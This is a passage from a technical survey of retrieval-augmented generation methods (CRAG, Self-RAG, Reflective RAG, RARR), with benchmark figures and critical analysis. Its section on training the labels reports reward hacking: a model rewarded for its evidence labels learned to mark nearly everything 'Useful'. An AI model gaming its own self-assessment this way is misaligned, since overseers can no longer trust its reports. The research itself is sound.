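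| CRAG without strip filtering | 49.8% | −5.1 |

Adding web results to every question improved plain RAG by 1.7 points, so web access explains part of the 4.4-point gain. The other 2.7 points come from grading and filtering.

Removing any one of CRAG's three actions lowers its score by 0.5 to 1.7 points. This is a mild test, because questions that can no longer trigger Correct or Incorrect fall into Ambiguous and still get useful text. A harsher test forces the same action on every question. The best fixed choice, always Ambiguous, scored 52.7%, about 2.2 points below choosing among the three actions. The strip filter matters more than the three-way decision CRAG is famous for. Removing the filter lowers the score by 5.1 points and leaves CRAG slightly worse than plain RAG.

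Filtering alone helps less. "Always Correct", which filters without a web search or a decision step, beats plain RAG by only 1.9 points. Filtering may help more once web text is added to the prompt, because the model's attention is then split across more text.

The smallest differences could easily be due to chance, since half a point is seven questions. The order was similar with a second answering model, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned for Self-RAG. There, CRAG raised accuracy from 52.8% to 59.8%, removing an action lowered it by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and removing the filter lowered it by 5.6. Much smaller tests can't establish whether a component helps. In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), removing the corrective loop lowered recall by 6.6 points on 19 questions, with a confidence interval from a 21.4-point loss to a 6.2-point gain.

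With Llama-2, CRAG also beat plain RAG on three other datasets, by 2.8 points on biographies, 10.3 on multiple-choice science questions and 10.6 on true-or-false health claims. The figure for health claims is hard to interpret, because Llama-2 often failed to output "true" or "false".

### The evaluator's accuracy and cost

The evaluator judged PopQA's search results correctly 84.3% of the time. The 2024 version of ChatGPT did so 58.0% of the time with a plain prompt, 62.4% when told to think step by step, and 64.7% when given worked examples.

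This comparison favours the small model, which had trained on more than 12,000 other PopQA questions. The two models also had different tasks. The prompt asked ChatGPT whether a passage had the exact information to answer the question, while the small model had learned to recognise the right article. If the test labels followed article titles, as the training labels did, ChatGPT was marked wrong when it correctly rejected passages that came from the right article but lacked the answer.

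The evaluator takes little computation. Yan and colleagues estimated the arithmetic per token, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs), and measured the time per question. Their Self-CRAG combines CRAG with Self-RAG.

| System | Seconds per question | TFLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.363 | 26.5 |
| CRAG | 0.512 | 27.2 |
| Self-RAG | 0.741 | 26.5 to 132.4 |
| Self-CRAG | 0.908 | 27.2 to 80.2 |

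CRAG needs roughly 3% more arithmetic and 41% more time (an extra 0.15 seconds) than plain RAG during generation. These estimates leave out retrieval and data processing, and so presumably the time spent searching the web and downloading pages, which a user would be likely to notice more.

### A reproduction with free components

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt CRAG without its commercial parts. The rebuilt system kept the released evaluator and the PopQA thresholds, but used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to write the answers and Wikipedia's search instead of Google's. On 1,385 PopQA questions, accuracy rose from 51.4% with plain RAG to 54.4% with CRAG.

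This supports the original result, though less firmly than it looks from the similar totals. The plain system read only the top passage, whereas CRAG could draw strips from all the passages, so part of the three-point gain may come from reading more. Yalavarthi ran each system once and gives no confidence intervals. The 54.4% run also appears to have used no web search, so when the passages were graded Incorrect, the model answered from memory without them.

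| Action | Questions | Accuracy | Right answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% | 589 |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% | 73 |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% | 91 |
| All | 1,385 | 54.4% | 753 |

Yalavarthi reports a 26.7-point improvement over plain RAG by wrongly comparing scores on different sets of questions. Plain RAG's 51.4% covers all the questions, while CRAG's 78.1% covers only the Correct group, for which the retriever had found a promising passage. Plain RAG would also score above 51.4% on that group. If the two systems did equally well on everything else, CRAG's gain within the Correct group would be about 5.5 points.

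The type of question also helps explain why accuracy was higher under Incorrect than under Ambiguous. Phi-3-mini could often guess a country or a sport from memory. Under Incorrect, it correctly answered 73% of questions asking for a country and 55% of those asking for a sport, but none asking for an author, composer or film director.

The web-search figures are hard to reconcile. Accuracy on Ambiguous questions rose from 19.3% to 23.0% when Wikipedia search was added, a gain of 3.7 points, not the 4.7 that Yalavarthi reports. That is about 14 more right answers, which should have raised the total to roughly 55.4%, but the reported total fell to 53.2%. These figures can both be true only if the other two groups lost about 30 right answers between them, and nothing in the description of the method, which adds the search for Ambiguous questions, explains such a loss. The reproduction therefore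 can't show whether CRAG's web search helps.

Yalavarthi used SHAP, which estimates how much each token raises or lowers a model's output, to examine what the evaluator had learned. The evaluator seems to match names, mainly the kinds of name common in its training data, more than it compares meanings. When the question about Henry Feilden was paired with the article on him, the token "Henry" raised the score by 0.150. When the question was paired with a passage about mitochondria, the same token lowered the score by 0.280. A passage that correctly answered "Who directed Titanic?" scored poorly, and the first part of the film's name lowered its score most.

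This analysis covers only nine examples, but the evaluator's grades on other questions are consistent with it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that rarely name anyone, the evaluator graded 88.3% as Ambiguous. Accuracy there was nearly the same with CRAG (85.2%) as with plain RAG (84.8%), probably because Phi-3-mini could answer most of the questions without retrieved text.

### On topic but without the answer

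PopQA also includes 40 questions about people's religion. The evaluator graded most of these searches Correct, but the system answered only 5.0% of the questions correctly. Yalavarthi attributes this to passages that were about the right person but didn't mention a religion.

In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) illustrate the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with the question of which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that the error appears when a server can't find a page is relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory. A passage that traces the number to room 404 at CERN is sufficient.

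The formal definition comes from Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*. A question $Q$ has sufficient context $C$ if and only if there is some answer $A'$ that is plausible for $Q$ given the information in $C$. The definition doesn't mention the right answer, so a system can apply it while running, when nobody has yet told it what the right answer is. It also means that sufficient passages can be false. (The room at CERN is in fact a legend.)

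Small details can decide whether passages are sufficient to answer a question. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the two together are sufficient. *SURE-RAG* (2026) emphasises that sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages. CRAG's rule can't capture that because it uses only the best passage's score. In the *Armada* example, the article on the novel might well score above 0.59 by itself and trigger Correct, and CRAG would then never search for the author's other books.

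Joren and colleagues found that a prompted model could judge fairly well whether passages contained enough information to answer a question. On 115 difficult cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels 93% of the time when given one worked example and 87% without it. Checking whether the passages contained the known right answer matched the labels 81% of the time, but that check can't be used on a new question, whose answer isn't yet known.

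### Answering with too little evidence

Ideally, a model given insufficient passages would abstain unless it could answer correctly without them. But the models that Joren and colleagues tested often became more likely to answer when given passages of any kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and on 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Some of that increase may come from harder questions, since passages are more likely to be insufficient when a question is difficult.

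A system that refuses to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many right answers. The larger models were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, as with yes/no questions. In other cases, the model had learned the answer in training, or it combined one fact from the passages with another from training. For instance, the passages might list the actresses in a film, and the model might have learned which of them also appeared in a particular television series.

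Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. Their logistic regression estimates the risk of a wrong answer as

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s),$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence, $s$ is 1 for sufficient passages and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The system abstains when the risk is above a chosen limit. For a given share of questions answered, this matched or beat the accuracy of using confidence alone, but the gain varied a lot. For Gemma on HotpotQA it exceeded 10 points at the strictest settings, but for Gemma on MuSiQue the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight at all.

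These models are now old, and newer ones might do better, but small open models still have the problem. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some also refused too often, and one refused 29.7% of the questions with sufficient passages.

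### Testing the graders

Chen and colleagues also compared the graders. Their example is the question "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. Replacing the second passage with one about the film's awards keeps the set on topic but removes the answer. They built thousands of these pairs, each with one sufficient and one insufficient set, from six datasets and measured how often each grader scored the sufficient set higher. Random guessing would score 0.5.

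| Grader | Average score | Score on its worst dataset | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG's evaluator | 0.632 | 0.549 | 39.4 ms |
| Self-RAG's grader | 0.746 | 0.644 | 44.3 ms |
| Sufficient-context prompt, 1.5B model | 0.540 | 0.514 | 5,566 ms |
| Sufficient-context prompt, GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.676 | – |
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 | 36.5 ms |

CRAG's evaluator did only moderately better than chance, as one would expect from a model that had learned to recognise the right article. Joren and colleagues' prompt worked well on GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, but hardly at all on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

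Chen and colleagues' RINSE adds up three scores. The first measures whether every part of the question has a match somewhere in the passages. The second comes from a small reading model and measures whether any passage contains a phrase that looks like an answer. For the third, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reads the best five passages together, and RINSE measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient passages usually produce. RINSE corrects each score for the number of passages, because raw scores tend to rise with that number.

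RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is less clear than it looks from the averages. Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so it rated both sets the same in 26% to 57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half a point. On SQuAD 2.0, where annotators wrote unanswerable questions to look answerable, both Luna and Self-RAG's grader beat RINSE.

Such tests are also easy to get wrong. On SQuAD 2.0, counting the words that a question shares with a passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The same count scored only 0.573 at separating answerable questions from the annotators' unanswerable ones. A grader could therefore score well on a carelessly built test without judging whether the passage contains enough to answer the question, a danger that *SURE-RAG* also describes.

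Better ranking doesn't necessarily lead to good decisions about whether a model should answer. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE to make that decision for the 12 models, the average share of insufficient cases the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

### Searching for what is missing

A grader can name the missing fact as well as give a score. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" After one search, the system may have found that the director is Chris Columbus but not where he was born. The judge, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, marks the evidence as insufficient and fills in a short form describing what is missing, with Chris Columbus as the target and country of birth as the attribute. The system adds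 those words to the original question and searches again, up to four times. It keeps only the useful sentences from each batch of results, so the prompt stays short.

With the fine-tuned judge, Llama-3 8B reached an exact match of 43.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 27.5% without a judge. The 15.8-point gap combines two effects, because the judge decides when to stop and also supplies the next query. The same judge without fine-tuning gave 39.2%, so most of the gain came from adding the judge rather than from fine-tuning it. The time per question rose from 0.38 seconds for a single search to 1.61 seconds.

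The judge wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 6.44% of cases and wrongly declared it insufficient in 31.60%. The second error is less of a problem for accuracy, since a needless search usually does less harm than an answer based on incomplete evidence. The 31.60% figure may also overstate the judge's errors. Li and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient if the system had retrieved all the right articles, but the judge saw only the sentences kept from them. If the system had dropped the crucial sentence, the judge was right to call the evidence insufficient.

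*ReflectiveRAG*, which Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) presented in the EACL industry track, follows a similar plan without training the controller by reinforcement learning. A small language model judges whether the evidence is sufficient and rewrites the query if it isn't. A separate filter compares embeddings to remove repetitive or irrelevant passages. Verma and colleagues tested the system on two public datasets and an internal one, with 50 million web pages mixed in as distractors. Exact match was 2.7 points higher than with strong competing systems, and the evidence was 30.88% less redundant. They reported an added delay of 18 milliseconds. This is hard to compare with the extra 1.2 seconds in *S2G-RAG*, because Li and colleagues measured that delay against a single search, and the gap would be much smaller against a system that already searches several times.

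Google has put a sufficiency check into a commercial product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor asking about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies. The checking agent reads the passages and a rough draft, reports the gap and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. Google advertises accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard RAG, but that figure covers the whole system, including planning and query rewriting, so the check's contribution is unknown.

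Searching again can also undo a correct decision to abstain. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of when models should decline to answer, a single search raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. Joren and colleagues saw the opposite, perhaps because the questions in *DeclineCraft* are about unfamiliar things that are clearly missing from the passages. The rate then fell when the models could judge their own evidence and keep searching. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly declined to answer a question about an unfamiliar entity after one search, but then searched further, found a passage about a different entity, Magma Cubes, and used it to answer.

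## Training a model to grade its own sources and sentences

In CRAG and S2G-RAG, one model grades the passages and another writes the answer. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a single model to do both. It adds new entries, called reflection tokens, to the model's vocabulary. Each token stands for a grade, and the model predicts it just as it predicts words, so the grades appear within the text it writes.

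### Four kinds of grade

| Grade | What it judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether the next sentence needs a search | yes, no, continue |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the question | relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Whether a passage backs up the new sentence | fully, partially, not at all (or contradicts it) |
| Usefulness | Whether the response is helpful | 1 to 5 |

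"Continue" lets the model write another sentence from the passage it already has. The usefulness grade deliberately excludes truth, so a helpful, informative response can get a 5 even if it is false. Only the support grade is based on comparing the text with evidence, and each sentence is compared with a single passage.

In one test, the model wrote that the British businessman Rory Tapner had been chief executive of the private bank Coutts since 2010. According to the passage, Tapner was appointed in 2010 but stepped down in 2015. The model graded its own sentence as contradicted.

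### Choosing between candidate sentences

Self-RAG builds an answer one sentence at a time:

1. From the question and the text so far, the model predicts the retrieval grade. If the grade is "no", the model writes the next sentence from memory and grades only its usefulness.
2. If the grade is "yes", the retriever searches with the question and the previous sentence, and usually returns five or ten passages.
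3. For each passage separately, the model predicts relevance, writes a candidate sentence, and predicts support and usefulness.
4. The system scores the candidates, keeps the best two and extends each of them in the same way. At the end, it returns the sequence with the best score.

A designer can make searches more or less frequent by setting a threshold $\delta$. The system then searches whenever

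$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta.$$

Asai and colleagues used 0.2 for most tasks, so a search could happen even when "no" was almost four times as likely as "yes".

For a candidate sentence $y_t$ written from passage $d$, with question $x$ and earlier text $y_{<t}$, the score is

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + w_{\text{rel}}\, s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\, s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\, s_{\text{use}}.$$

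Each $s$ is roughly the probability of the best grade divided by the total probability of all grades of that kind. The full version also counts "partially supported" as half, and the five usefulness grades as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The default weights $w$ are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

Suppose a user asks what Ernest Cline is known for. The model writes candidate A from a page about the film *Ready Player One*: "Cline wrote and directed *Ready Player One*." The page credits Cline only as a co-writer of the screenplay. The model writes candidate B from the article on Cline: "Cline wrote the novel *Ready Player One*." The numbers below are invented.

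| Candidate | Probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.30 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.2 |

A is the more probable sentence, but B scores higher because its passage supports it better. With a support weight of $w$ instead of 1, A would score $1.6 + 0.4w$ and B would score $1.3 + 0.9w$, so B scores higher only if $w$ is above 0.6.

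A sentence's own probability may matter even less in practice than it does here. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, while the grades can add up to 2.5. Unless the software corrects for length, the grades will usually determine which long sentence is chosen. A designer who wants a stricter rule can discard every candidate with a "not supported" grade.

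### From GPT-4's labels to the model's own

Paying people to grade every sentence of a training set would have been expensive, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 47,000 examples, using a separate prompt for each kind of grade. They then trained a critic, a copy of Llama-2 7B, to reproduce those labels. The critic annotated 145,619 existing pairs of instructions and responses. Wherever it judged that a sentence needed evidence, the software inserted a passage and the critic's grades.

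Finally, the answering model learned to predict the responses $y$ and the grades $r$ together:

$$\max_{\mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)} \log p_{\mathcal{M}}(y, r \mid x).$$

The training loss excludes errors in predicting the inserted passages, because the retriever will supply those passages. The system doesn't need the critic after training. The method is ordinary supervised training, which takes far less compute than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

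Asai and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-4's labels of each kind by hand, and then measured how often the critic agreed with GPT-4.

| Grade | Human agreement with GPT-4 | Critic's agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 95% | 93.8% |
| Relevance | 95% | 80.2% |
| Support | 90% | 93.5% |
| Usefulness | 80% | 73.5% |

The errors accumulate from one stage to the next. If GPT-4's mistakes on relevance are independent of the critic's, the critic agrees with a human about

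$$0.95 \times 0.802 + 0.05 \times 0.198 \approx 77\%$$

of the time, and the answering model learns from those labels. (The second term covers the cases where two mistakes cancel out.) The first column is also shaky, since 95% of 20 examples is 19.

Training also differs from use in what the retriever searches with. For the training set, it searched with the question and the complete response. At run time, the response isn't complete yet, so the searches are probably worse than the ones the model learned from. The training set does include some failures, because when no passage was relevant and supported the sentence, the software inserted one at random with its bad grades.

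### What the training gained

The table gives accuracy in per cent on four datasets. The last column gives citation precision on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. Citation precision measures whether the cited passages fully support the claims.

| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | Health claims | School science | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no search | 29.3 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 | – |
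| ChatGPT with search | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with search | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 5.0 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

The fine-tuned Llama-2 is the most informative comparison, because it learned from the same instructions and responses without the passages or grades. Self-RAG 7B beat it by 1.5 to 9.1 points on the four accuracy tests and by 61.9 points on citations. Some of the citation gap arises because Self-RAG writes each sentence from one passage, so it always has a source to cite.

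Self-RAG outperformed ChatGPT on only some tests of question answering and reasoning, although Asai and colleagues write that it does better on both. ChatGPT without search beat the 13B model on TriviaQA and on school science questions. Good citations also didn't guarantee complete answers. On ASQA, Self-RAG 13B scored 31.7 for correctness, compared with 40.7 for ChatGPT with search and 34.8 for Alpaca 13B, an open model with the same retriever but no grading.

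Asai and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, using a smaller training set of 50,000 examples. On PopQA, switching off retrieval at run time lowered the score by 20.8 points, while training without the grades, on the top passage alone, lowered it by 2.9. PopQA asks about obscure subjects, so it isn't surprising that the search matters much more than the grading. The grades helped more clearly in long answers with citations, where ignoring the support score while choosing sentences made the results worse.

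Changing the weights changes the system's behaviour without retraining. When Asai and colleagues raised the support weight on ASQA, citation precision rose and fluency fell. They explain that longer, more fluent text tends to contain more claims that its citations don't fully support. A system can therefore raise the share of supported claims by making fewer claims, which may be why the 7B model beat the 13B model on the factual accuracy of biographies, by 81.2 to 80.2. The 7B model often wrote shorter answers that stayed close to the passages.

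Self-RAG also relied heavily on the passages it retrieved. Only 2% of its correct answers on PopQA and TriviaQA were missing from the retrieved text, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models. This makes its answers easier to check, but the system is less able to answer when the search fails.

### What the grades can't fix

Self-RAG's procedure doesn't work on a model that hasn't had the training. When Yan and colleagues tried it with plain Llama-2 7B, it scored 29.0% on PopQA, compared with 50.5% for plain RAG with the same model. An untuned model hasn't learned what the reflection tokens mean, so its grades are close to useless and can steer it away from good passages. Moving Self-RAG to a newer model requires repeating the training, whereas CRAG's evaluator works with any answering model.

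The grades also can't fix a bad search. They rank the candidates generated from the retrieved passages, so even if every passage is irrelevant, the system still picks the highest-ranked candidate. A strict rule could discard them all, but the procedure has no step for rewriting the query or trying another source. The retriever includes the previous sentence in its next query, much as IRCoT does, but this only helps if the model writes down the intermediate fact, which it may not do when a question asks for a short answer.

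The model can also give wrong grades. For the PopQA question "Who is the author of *The Lie*?", the retriever found a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris. The model used the same weights to answer "Sam Harris" and to grade the passage relevant, the answer fully supported and the response 5 out of 5.

The model doesn't grade every sentence for support. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, it correctly graded its first sentence as fully supported. It then chose "continue" and added that Bodrov was born in Moscow and was president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. The passage mentioned neither fact, and the model gave neither sentence a support grade.

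### Labels without a teacher

GPT-4's labels are also limited because they record whether a passage looks relevant to GPT-4, while a small model may already know what the passage contains or may misread it. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* replaces single-token grades with reasoning that the model writes itself. The model judges the passages' relevance, selects evidence and then analyses its own reasoning. With only 2,000 training examples, the method performed comparably to GPT-4 on four datasets.

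*Reflective RAG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves the grading into a search loop and takes the labels from the model's own probabilities. (It is unrelated to Verma and colleagues' ReflectiveRAG, and its team is not the Wu and colleagues who measured needless searches.) In each round, the model reasons, writes a query, receives one passage and labels it Useful, Redundant or Confusing. It should draw on a useful passage and rely less on a redundant one. It should ignore a confusing passage and then reason or search again. The label thus influences the model's next action, whereas a grade in Self-RAG helps choose between sentences.

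To make training data, Wu and colleagues had the untrained model work through questions whose answers they knew, and kept the runs that ended correctly. They then checked each label against perplexity, a measure that is low when a model gives a text high probability. For the right answer $A$ and the passage $o_t$ from round $t$, they computed

$$\Delta_t = \log \text{PPL}(A \mid \text{history without } o_t) - \log \text{PPL}(A \mid \text{history with } o_t).$$

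$\Delta_t$ is the average rise in the log-probability of the answer's tokens when the passage is present. If the answer is a single token, "1988", and the passage raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.4, then $\Delta_t = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the passage instead lowers it to 0.05, then $\Delta_t = -\ln 2 \approx -0.69$.

The half of the positive values furthest from zero get the label Useful, and the corresponding half of the negative values get Confusing. The quarter of each group closest to zero get Redundant. No rule covers the remaining quarter of each group, so presumably the model's original label stands. When a correction changes a label, the model rewrites the rest of the run from that point, starting from a short sentence such as an instruction to ignore the passage. The supervised training used 22,000 runs that were still correct after this step.

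The method needs the right answer, so it works only in training. At run time, the model has to predict the label. The method can also undervalue the first step of a multi-hop question. In the *Armada* example, the article on the novel is essential, but if the model can't yet connect the novel's author to *Ready Player One*, the article may barely change the probability of the right answer and be labeled Redundant.

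### Blocking an early answer

The second training stage uses reinforcement learning. The model produces five runs for each question, and training makes the runs with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer adds 0.8 to a run's reward, and the correct format adds 0.2.

Wu and colleagues added two things to this standard recipe. One is a rule that if the model starts to answer when its latest label is Confusing, the system blocks the answer and forces at least one more step of searching or reasoning. The rule also applies after training. In one HotpotQA example, the model had to find when the sequel to a film with a character called "Johnny 5" came out. It labelled the first search result, *Johnny English Reborn*, Confusing but still answered "1986", the year of the original film. The system blocked that answer, and another search found *Short Circuit 2*, from 1988.

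The other addition keeps the labels from losing their meaning. A penalty, the KL divergence, grows as the model's predictions move away from those it made after supervised training. For the label tokens, the weight of the penalty at step $t$ is

$$\alpha(t) = \beta + (\alpha_0 - \beta)\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where $\alpha_0 = 0.005$, $\beta = 0.001$ and $T = 300$ steps. The penalty on labels is therefore five times as strong as the penalty on other text at the start, three times as strong halfway through, and equal to it at the end.

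Training does not reward the labels themselves. In early attempts to reward them, the model learned to label nearly everything Useful and avoid the other two labels. Exploiting a reward this way is called reward hacking, and Wu and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

### Reflective RAG's results

Wu and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on five datasets, three of them multi-hop. Each search returned one passage from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which helps explain the low scores. The table shows exact-match scores, in per cent, averaged over the five datasets.

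| System | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 17.6 | 18.2 |
| Self-RAG (Llama-2) | – | 15.8 |
| Search-R1 | 23.6 | 26.7 |
| Reflective RAG | 25.6 | 27.8 |

Self-RAG's exact-match score may understate how well the method works, because it ran on the older Llama-2 and exact match penalises the full-sentence answers it tends to give. But it also trailed plain RAG on HotpotQA by the more lenient F1, scoring 24.4 against 30.7.

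Search-R1 is the most important comparison because it learned to search from answer rewards without any labels. Reflective RAG beats it by 2.0 points with the smaller model and 1.0 with the larger. Wu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the one-point lead could be due to chance. They also didn't test models above 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model may make fewer of the mistakes that the labels are meant to catch.

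They removed parts of the system in tests on the 3B model.

| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Untrained model in the same loop | 13.6 |
| Supervised training only | 16.5 |
| Without label correction | 22.8 |
| Without the forced extra step | 22.8 |
| Without the extra penalty on labels | 25.0 |
| Full system | 25.6 |

Supervised training on the labels added 2.9 points, and reinforcement learning added another 9.1. Without either label correction or the forced step, the system scored slightly below Search-R1. The penalty on labels mattered least, and on 2WikiMultihopQA the system did better without it.

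The extra search might help because the labels identify the right time for it, or because another search usually helps at any time. Wu and colleagues tested these explanations with the 7B model by changing the rule after training.

| Rule at run time | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never force another search | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| Force one after a Confusing label | 37.7% | 30.3% |
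| Always force one | 37.3% | 31.3% |

They conclude that forcing a search every time gives smaller gains. That holds for Natural Questions, but searching every time gave the best result on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from the additional search, and the label's main contribution is that the model doesn't have to search on every question.

The search counts fit that reading. With the 7B model, Reflective RAG averaged 1.60 to 1.83 searches per question on three datasets, compared with 2.21 to 2.92 for Search-R1. It was slightly more accurate with 28% to 37% fewer searches. With the 3B model, it searched more than Search-R1 on all three datasets, for example 1.96 times against 1.47 on HotpotQA, so part of its larger accuracy lead there may come from the extra searches.

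## Checking a draft answer and revising it

Self-RAG and Reflective RAG grade evidence while the model is still working towards an answer. Other systems check a draft for mistakes after the model has finished it. These systems don't need access to the model's weights, so they also work on text from a commercial model.

### Correcting one wrong date

Suppose a model drafts this: "Justice A. K. Mathur headed India's 7th Central Pay Commission. It began in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016." The last date is wrong, because the commission reported in November 2015. The example comes, slightly reworded, from *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022). RARR searches for evidence after a model has written its text, then edits the text to match. (Gao also led the work on HyDE, with other colleagues.)

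A full correction has five steps. The questions below are illustrative, and step 5 goes beyond what RARR does.

1. **Split the draft into claims.** This draft has three: who headed the commission, when it began and when it reported. RARR has Google's PaLM write a question for each point, such as "When did the 7th Central Pay Commission submit its report?" It generates three sets of questions and merges them, in case one set misses a claim.
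2. **Find evidence.** RARR sends each question to Google, cuts the top five pages into snippets of four sentences and keeps the most relevant snippet. For the report date, it finds a page that gives 19 November 2015.
3. **Judge support.** PaLM writes down the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the snippet implies, and then decides whether they agree. The chair and the starting year pass, but 2016 and 2015 don't agree.
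4. **Rewrite the failed claim.** PaLM identifies the words to change and replaces "2016" with "2015". RARR rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the text.
5. **Check again.** The system tests the new date against the evidence and looks for other sentences that relied on the old one. RARR compares each new snippet with the latest version of the text, but it has no final pass over the whole.

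The user gets the corrected text and up to five snippets that support it.

Faithfulness has risen from two claims in three to all three. Gao and colleagues count whole sentences instead, so the single wrong date cost the draft its second sentence and a score of 50%. A score like that is easy to cheat, since an editor could reach 100% by replacing the draft with a copy of a retrieved page. They therefore also measure how much of the draft $x$ survives in the revision $y$:

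$$\text{preservation} = I \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x, y)}{\text{length}(x)},\, 0\right).$$

$I$ is 1 if the revision keeps the draft's intent and 0 otherwise, and Lev counts the single-character changes. Correcting the date changes one character in about 130, so preservation is 0.99. EFEC, an older editor, cut the same draft to one sentence giving the year the commission began. The evidence fully supports that sentence, but it omits the chair and the report.

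### A supported claim can be false

On passages that PaLM wrote in answer to Natural Questions, RARR raised the share of supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4%. EFEC reached 48.3% but kept the intent of only 16% of the passages, compared with 90% for RARR. More than half of the sentences still lacked support after RARR's edits, partly because RARR tends to leave a claim unchanged when it can't find evidence on it. PaLM is obsolete, but the approach is still relevant, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) compares a newer method, FIDES, with RARR.

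Some of RARR's edits made the text worse. One draft correctly said that the police series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page about reruns on MeTV and changed the draft to match. Rewriting only the failed claim is also unsafe when other claims depend on it. Another draft said that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected five fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged.

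Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" because a source that supports a claim may itself be wrong. In one of their examples, the draft contains the claim that California grows more peaches than any other state. A search with that sentence found an article that supported it. A search with the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that put South Carolina first, and RARR edited the draft to match. Gao and colleagues use the example to show that searching with the draft's own words encourages confirmation bias, which is a good reason to ask neutral questions. But California grows far more peaches than South Carolina, so the edit seems to have replaced a true claim with a false one that had a source.

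### Hiding the draft from the checker

Without a search, a model can check its draft only against its own memory, and it tends to repeat the draft's contents when the draft is in the prompt. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that addresses this repetition. The model writes a draft and questions that test the draft's facts, then answers each question in a fresh prompt that leaves the draft out. It compares the answers with the draft and rewrites it.

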